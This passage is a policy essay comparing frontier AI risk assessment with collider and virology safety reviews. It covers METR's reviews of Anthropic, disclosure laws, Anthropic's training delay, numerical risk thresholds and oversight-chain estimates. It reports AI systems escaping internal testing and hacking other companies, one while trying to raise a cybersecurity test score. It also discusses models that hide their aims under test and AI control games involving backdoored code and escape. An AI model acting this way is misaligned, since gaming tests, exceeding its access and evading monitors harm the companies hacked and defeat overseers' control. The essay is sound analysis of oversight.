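Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in October, and the reviewers say they changed only minor wording and some points of method after hearing from the company. METR published harsh findings under these terms, which reflects well on both organizations. We can infer less about reviews in general, because readers never see one that a developer has vetoed.

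The terms then improved when Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The announcement came five days before the misalignment review, too late to govern it. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

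The right to redact still matters a great deal. The first major report to come from the deeper access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

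The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal standard for an accountant's independence.

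The point about ties is fair, though the reviews don't seem to favour Anthropic. The point about authority is stronger. If METR thought a model was too dangerous to use, it could only tell the public, and Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access if it disliked the findings.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and they had no right to approve the joint report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

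### The case for assessing oneself

CERN's defenders said that only particle physicists could follow the subject. AI developers can make a stronger version of this argument, because much of the evidence exists only inside their companies. Outsiders could check the white-dwarf calculation from published papers, but they need permission to examine an unreleased model or its training data. Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help people misuse a model and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators also need the expertise to know how a test can mislead them.

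Outside review can also be slow. The American virology review took more than three years, while Anthropic published its findings on Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1 within one summer. A company that waits for an outside verdict on each model could fall behind competitors that don't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that a responsible company near the front can pull the others along in a "Race to the Top". Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build it.

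He is right that this distinguishes AI from a collider, where dangerous strangelets either can exist or cannot. But it also makes outside review more important, because the risk estimate then depends on how well the company does its job. The August report describes one failure of this kind. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters were not running on chats with its contractors, about 133 million in all. Any safety argument that assumed the filters were running was wrong about those chats, for a reason unrelated to anyone's understanding of AI.

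Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders could yet verify much, even with full access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She also considers companies' claims too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather evaluators investigate and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists with no stake in the companies could form their own views and judge whether the evaluators had been too friendly. On this view, the November redactions withheld the part that other scientists would need.

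Speed is the developers' weakest reason, because they set the pace themselves. METR wrote that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would have needed more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk, but mostly leaves the assessment to them. The main rules are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

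| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, as a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Risk assessment | A full assessment before a model goes on the EU market | A published framework, and a summary of the assessment with each new frontier model | A published framework, on the Californian pattern |
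| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | Optional |
| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office gets a report, and the public at most a summary | The public, with redactions, while a state office gets summaries about internal use | The public, with redactions, and a new state office |

The European rules go furthest. A developer that signs the Code must use qualified outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on the market.

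California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives voluntary policies some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility. Lawmakers considered requiring annual outside audits from 2030 but dropped the idea before the bill passed in September 2025. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that became law.

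More was cut from the RAISE Act before it reached its final form. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of the three came to an acceptable-risk threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's, and the amendments of early 2026 removed the prohibition.

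Congress may still override state laws. Amodei now argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states are free to exceed. He adds, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better.

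### A delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had, and wanted at least six weeks to work on both. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

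Anthropic held back an expensive project because it judged its own precautions inadequate, before anyone had forced it to. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN did this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones.

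OpenAI had paused training its own models earlier in the year, under more pressure, though that too was the company's decision. Its AI had broken into the systems of the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

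Other research at Anthropic continues during its delay, and the forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says their model probably understates the effect a little. They thought the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures are unreliable as forecasts because they come from a model of a process nobody has observed. The reasoning behind the comparison is still sensible, because a company that postpones one training run can keep improving its methods in the meantime.

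Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, had objected to earlier slowdowns for a different reason. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Outsiders cannot easily check what security standard Anthropic is waiting to meet, and Anthropic will decide when it has met that standard.

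Amodei wants others to hold part of that power. He proposes requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and testing by the government or organisations it licenses. He also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland's group supports giving the government this power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

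## Which collider and virus-research practices would work for frontier AI

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous training run, but someone would still have to work out which runs are dangerous. Physicists and virologists have argued over similar decisions for decades, and their critics proposed several practices that might have improved the risk assessments. Whether AI developers can adopt these practices depends partly on how well people understand AI, which is much less well than they understand colliders.

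### What AI developers lack

The physicists who assessed RHIC and the LHC started from theories that decades of experiments had tested, and they checked their conclusions against billions of years of natural collisions. AI developers have no theory that lets them calculate, from a model's design and training data, what it will try to do, and nothing in nature is similar enough for a comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. It reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production.

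Collider physicists also had a short list of disasters to rule out. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) worries that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He compares them to the lithium reaction in the Castle Bravo bomb, a danger that existed in nature before anyone knew to look for it. Nielsen admits that people's intuitions differ widely on whether such recipes exist. If they exist, no assessor can list them in advance, as collider physicists could with their disasters.

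Virologists have less theory than physicists, but they have accident records. A review of these records, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, finds a "clear but small" risk from laboratory accidents. Fouchier and his critics still reached very different estimates using such records, but each side could identify the factor it disputed.

In 2026, models escaped internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. These incidents show how safeguards fail, but it is hard to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from them. A laboratory infection is the first step in a known path to a pandemic, and Gryphon could estimate the chance of each further step. Nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped AI would lead to a global disaster.

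AI development is also organised differently. A collider is one machine with a start date, and most gain-of-function experiments are separate projects that need a grant. AI developers train one model after another, use each internally before release, and compete for customers throughout.

### More than 10%

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He was responding to a colleague's resignation over similar fears. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and was warning about a future without proper safeguards. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its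 safety message*.

A 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years is about 1% a year. With 8 billion people alive, that 10% means 800 million expected deaths, compared with at most 120 under the bound that Kent criticised at RHIC. The annual chance is also higher than estimates from virology. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extended Gryphon's results to the whole world and to deliberate misuse, and estimated a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year of a pandemic, which would probably leave most people alive.

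In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, argues that people at AI companies should stop publishing figures for existential risk from AI. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the Covid debates, by contrast, could study populations and earlier outbreaks. Hubinger's figure is a personal belief, but Gold expects the public to take it as an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job title.

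Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call this kind of estimate "pseudo-quantification". They object to basing policy on forecasts of rare or unique events unless the system is purely physical. By that test, a government could use a strangelet calculation to inform a decision, but not Hubinger's 10%.

The sceptics are right that nobody should treat the 10% as a measurement. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to show that the risk is tiny, which a developer must do if it bears the burden of proof. If Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 0.01%, which is 5,000 times the RHIC bound and means 800,000 expected deaths. A sceptic who thinks the figure is far more than a thousand times too high would need an argument for that.

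Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and that experts' guesses may be the best available, but recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require a single probability. Reviewers would then report the danger differently but would still have to investigate it.

### A threshold fixed in advance

Kent's main proposal would require a developer to state, before training a model, the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept and over what period. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because "severe public safety risks" does not include a probability. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that "meaningful uplift", the phrase developers use for help with biological weapons, identifies the right concern but is too vague to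 enforce consistently.

Writers on AI often borrow numerical risk limits from aviation and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American limit on aircraft failures that would prevent a safe landing, and two British limits on the risk of death from nuclear plants. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a looser aviation figure and a limit on damage to reactor cores. The table shows what each would permit if a regulator applied it unchanged to an AI system that ran all year and might kill everyone.

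| Limit in the original industry | Yearly chance it would allow | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour | About 8% | About 670 million |
| Reactor core damage below 10⁻⁴ a year | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| British nuclear risk, "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ a year | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| Aircraft failures below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | 0.0009% | 70,000 |
| British nuclear risk, "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶ a year | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

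These results are absurd because the regulators wrote their limits for much smaller accidents. If an airliner carries 300 people, the limit of 10⁻⁹ allows 3 × 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per flight-hour. Keeping the expected deaths per hour the same for an event that kills 8 billion gives a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ a year. That is 300 times looser than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, but no AI developer could show that it meets either limit.

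*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. It distinguishes individual risk (one person's yearly chance of being killed) from societal risk (the chance of an event with many deaths). A limit for AI has to address societal risk, which the British rule for waste sites may not have done. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that no single approach from other industries would suit every case.

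Many AI developers instead use marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they choose different baselines, and each choice sets a threshold that nobody has agreed to, as Gryphon's choice of the 1918 flu virus did.

A numerical limit is hard to enforce when nobody can measure whether a model meets it. A company told to stay below one in a million would probably work its risk assessment toward that number. People can at least test for capability thresholds. A weaker version could still work, in which a developer publishes a limit and explains why its capability thresholds and safeguards should keep the risk below it. Even the loose British ceiling of one in 10,000 a year would be useful. Hubinger's figure for all AI, not only Anthropic's, is about a hundred times higher, so Anthropic would have to explain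 why its own share was so much smaller.

### Reviewers with no stake

METR's reviews already give Anthropic some outside criticism. For reviewers to be independent in all four respects, a developer would have to open its models and records to people it neither chose nor paid, who could publish freely and had no career stake in the industry.

The collider debate suggests that career stakes are the hardest part. Johnson cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and described them as a restrictive, cohesive community. AI safety researchers also often know each other and move between the same few organisations.

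AI companies have discussed auditing each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of September 2026. They would bring expertise that few others have. But they would also have a conflict of interest, because a harsh audit would damage a competitor and a lenient one might earn leniency in return. The CERN physicists who studied RHIC were also interested parties, and they still found a serious flaw in the argument about the Moon. Rivals could therefore be useful critics, provided somebody else makes the final judgement.

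Developers can object that people without ties to the industry will know too little, and that wider access increases the risk of leaks. These objections are a reason to accept reviewers with some career ties to the industry, but they don't justify letting the developer choose the reviewers or control what they publish, because a public body could appoint and pay the same experts under strict security rules.

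### Putting a number on the safety case's own errors

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula adds the risk that remains if a safety argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed. To see how this could affect AI, suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance that a model kills everyone at one in a million. The case has eight claims, as Anthropic's does, and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors in the claims are unrelated, all eight are right with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. That leaves a 7.7% chance that at least one is wrong. Suppose a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, at 1%. The total is

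(0.923 × 0.000001) + (0.077 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00077

This probability is about one in 1,300, or 770 times the figure in the safety case. Expected deaths rise from 8,000 to about 6 million, nearly all from the possibility of a mistake.

In this example, making the claims more reliable would help more than refining the calculation. If the developer improves its calculation and reports one in ten million instead, the total hardly changes. If it makes each claim 99.9% reliable, the total falls nearly tenfold. Errors may be related, in which case the chance of at least one error would be lower than 7.7%. But several claims would then tend to fail together, and a catastrophe would be more likely when they did.

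A reliability of 99% is probably too high an estimate for claims about a model's goals or what it can hide. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors, even though the researchers were using established methods.

The numbers in the example are invented, and a developer could choose more favorable ones. Ord and colleagues suggest a partial check: see whether an assessment correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. An AI company could predict how often its monitoring will miss a forbidden action or how often a filter will be off, then publish the actual count. That record would include the eleven months when Anthropic had no biological filters on its contractors' chats. After a few years, outsiders would have some basis for the 99%, though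 still very little for the 1%.

Anyone who starts from Hubinger's 10% can largely ignore the correction for argument failure.

### Several independent arguments

An AI developer could copy Giddings and Mangano's layered case for the LHC's safety by arguing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried.

Researchers have worked on the argument from safeguards under the name "AI control", meaning precautions designed to hold even if a model deliberately works against them. Developers are beginning to apply these techniques to AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that the techniques are enough to make a powerful, possibly misaligned model safe to use.

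The three arguments are also less independent than they look. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. But suppose half of each argument's failures come from the same cause, a model that recognises tests and hides both its abilities and its aims. The chance that all three fail is then at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. The white dwarf evidence used for colliders does not carry this risk, because stars do not change their behaviour when they are observed.

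Developers can reduce the overlap by using evidence that a deceptive model would find hard to influence, such as physical limits on its access to computers. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and estimating the same risk with different models. An outside team could rerun a company's tests without seeing its results first. This would catch slips and bad statistics, but both teams could still be fooled in the same way.

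### The Compton constant

Engels, Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT went further than most in applying the atomic precedent to AI. They define the Compton constant as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. The name refers to the story of Compton's limit for the first atomic test. They call the story apocryphal and give the limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck reported.

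"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tries to measure the chance that oversight fails by having AI models play games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent. Its plan for superintelligence is a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. The chain is therefore weaker than a set of backup arguments, where one success is enough.

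The researchers compared models using chess-style ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten of every eleven games. They fitted curves showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general rating, then used the curves to predict how often the best chain of oversight would work across a 400-point gap in general rating.

| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
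|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. Success falls further as the gap widens.

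Tegmark said he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to that, but they are rates of losing a game. The models were told to deceive, and in Wargames another AI decided whether the escape had worked. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They present the method as a first step that would need tests in more realistic settings before it could give an estimate of the Compton constant.

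Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate the constant themselves. "It’s not enough to say ‘we feel good about it’," he told journalists, according to PC Gamer. He also hopes that a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules. A shared method would make it harder for a company to choose the calculation that gave the most favorable result, but any flaw in the method would affect every company's figure. For now, any such number would be about as well founded as Compton's.

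### Teams for and against

Ord and colleagues added repeated rounds of mutual criticism to Kent and Calogero's idea of opposing teams. AI companies already employ people to attack their models, for example by tricking the models into giving dangerous advice. To adopt the collider critics' proposal, companies would also have to pay people to attack the safety case and give them the same access as the people who wrote it.

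This practice doesn't require a settled theory. Kent found the gaps in the supernova argument by asking what it assumed, and METR's reviewers found weaknesses in Anthropic's report similarly. An opposing team at Anthropic might have asked whether the biological filters were running on every chat.

Engels and colleagues point out that AI systems debating each other may be better at arguing for some positions than others, whether or not those positions are true. The same applies to people. A talented opposing team can make any system sound dangerous, particularly one that nobody fully understands, and a weak team can make a dangerous system look safe. If the company's chief executive decides who has won, the exercise will improve the document without shifting the burden of proof.

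### A pause for the assessment

A government has no grants to withhold from an AI developer, so it would need a new law to make the developer hold back its next model until reviewers had finished. A developer could also choose to wait. An open letter in the summer of 2026 called for controls on the pace of AI development, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows that a company can stop a large training run by itself.

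Competition makes pausing difficult, because rivals that carry on may be less careful than the company that waits. This is a strong argument for making any pause apply to all the leading developers, but a weaker one against pausing at all, since a company can use it to excuse whatever it already wanted to do.

A pause also has to produce evidence about the risk. The American pause on virus research ended without an absolute estimate of the risk, and AI has no equivalent of the discovery that Calogero hoped would settle the strangelet question. During a pause on larger models, researchers could still study existing ones and test the claims on which a safety case depends.

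*Comprehension Audits* argues for a gate on automated AI research, where AI systems do much of the work of improving later ones. According to the paper, there is no known published work on how people could keep up with the large volume of code and experiments these systems produce. AI control techniques can limit what an agent does, but they do not show when the research as a whole has become too risky to continue. The gate would stop the research when people no longer understood it well enough, and it would not need a fixed schedule. Its weakness is that the company would have to recognise when that point had come and obey its own rule when it had the most to lose by stopping.

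### Raising capability in steps

A developer that followed Plaga's advice to CERN would limit how much more capable each model is than the last, and would state in advance which test results would make it stop.

Johnson points out that assessing an experiment may require knowledge that only the experiment can provide. The LHC's defenders, for instance, relied on Hawking radiation even though the collider itself might have produced the first evidence of it. AI developers similarly learn what a model can do by training it. Small steps let them learn this while the model is only slightly beyond those they have already studied.

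CERN could set the LHC's energy precisely, but AI developers cannot set a model's capability that way. They can limit computing power, but better training methods make models more capable with the same amount. METR could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do even after Anthropic had built it. Abilities may also appear suddenly, and a model that hides its aims until it can act on them would pass every earlier check.

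Each step carries some risk too. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance of losing control is p at each step, and the steps come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If the risk of losing control is 1% every six months, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 34 years. If the risk is 10%, that takes a little over three years. Splitting a large jump into ten small ones is therefore worthwhile only if each small jump carries less than about a tenth of the large one's risk. That may well be the case when developers learn from every step and are willing to stop. They lose most of the benefit if they treat each successful release as proof that the next one will be safe.

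### Renewed approval after a revision

Brookhaven's panel changed its case for RHIC in 2000, but Kent knew of no attempt to obtain a new authorisation. To avoid this, an AI developer would list the claims behind a decision to train or use a model. If any claim turned out to be wrong, the approval would lapse until someone made the decision again.

This would be among the easiest of these practices to adopt. It requires no probability estimate or theory of AI, and the 2026 American virus policy already includes a similar rule, a duty to stop and report. The rule is more necessary for AI than it was for colliders, because companies keep changing their models, safeguards and policies after the first approval.

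The rule could discourage honesty, since a company that risks losing its approval has a reason not to look for mistakes. Outside reviewers with the power to reopen a case would help, so the rule works best alongside independent review. The rule could also create too much paperwork if every small correction required a new decision. Limiting it to claims that could change the outcome would help with that.

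### Deaths that nobody expects

Most of these practices take money or time, and a company that skips them will usually suffer no harm. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt, 2017) explains why this leads to too little protection. It compares activities whose death toll is fairly predictable with activities that will most likely kill nobody but have a small chance of killing many.

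A factory that kills ten people every year and a laboratory that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10 million both have ten expected deaths a year. The factory's owners will face inquests, lawsuits and new rules. The laboratory has a 99.995% chance of running for fifty years without a death, so a director who spends nothing on safety will almost certainly look sensible.

Lipsitch and colleagues blame this partly on statistics, because common methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. There are also rational incentives to treat an unpredictable risk as smaller than it is. For example, a company can't pay out more in damages than it owns. At $5 million a life, 10 million deaths would cost $50 trillion, far more than any company is worth, so a firm that considers only its own losses will ignore most of the harm.

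They see no ethical reason to protect these lives less. They add that deaths which are unpredictable for one laboratory may become predictable for a whole society, just as a country can forecast its road deaths although no driver expects to kill anyone. This holds for accidents that happen often enough to average out, but not for extinction, which can happen only once, so governments can't wait to estimate its frequency from past cases.

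Their remedies include regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, had already proposed pricing the danger that gain-of-function research imposes on outsiders. Insurance would add a reviewer who loses money by underestimating the risk, which neither Brookhaven nor CERN had. It could work reasonably well for moderate AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Insurers would struggle to set premiums for larger ones because they have few past claims to go on, and no insurer could pay for the largest. Regulation would have to be the main safeguard against those.
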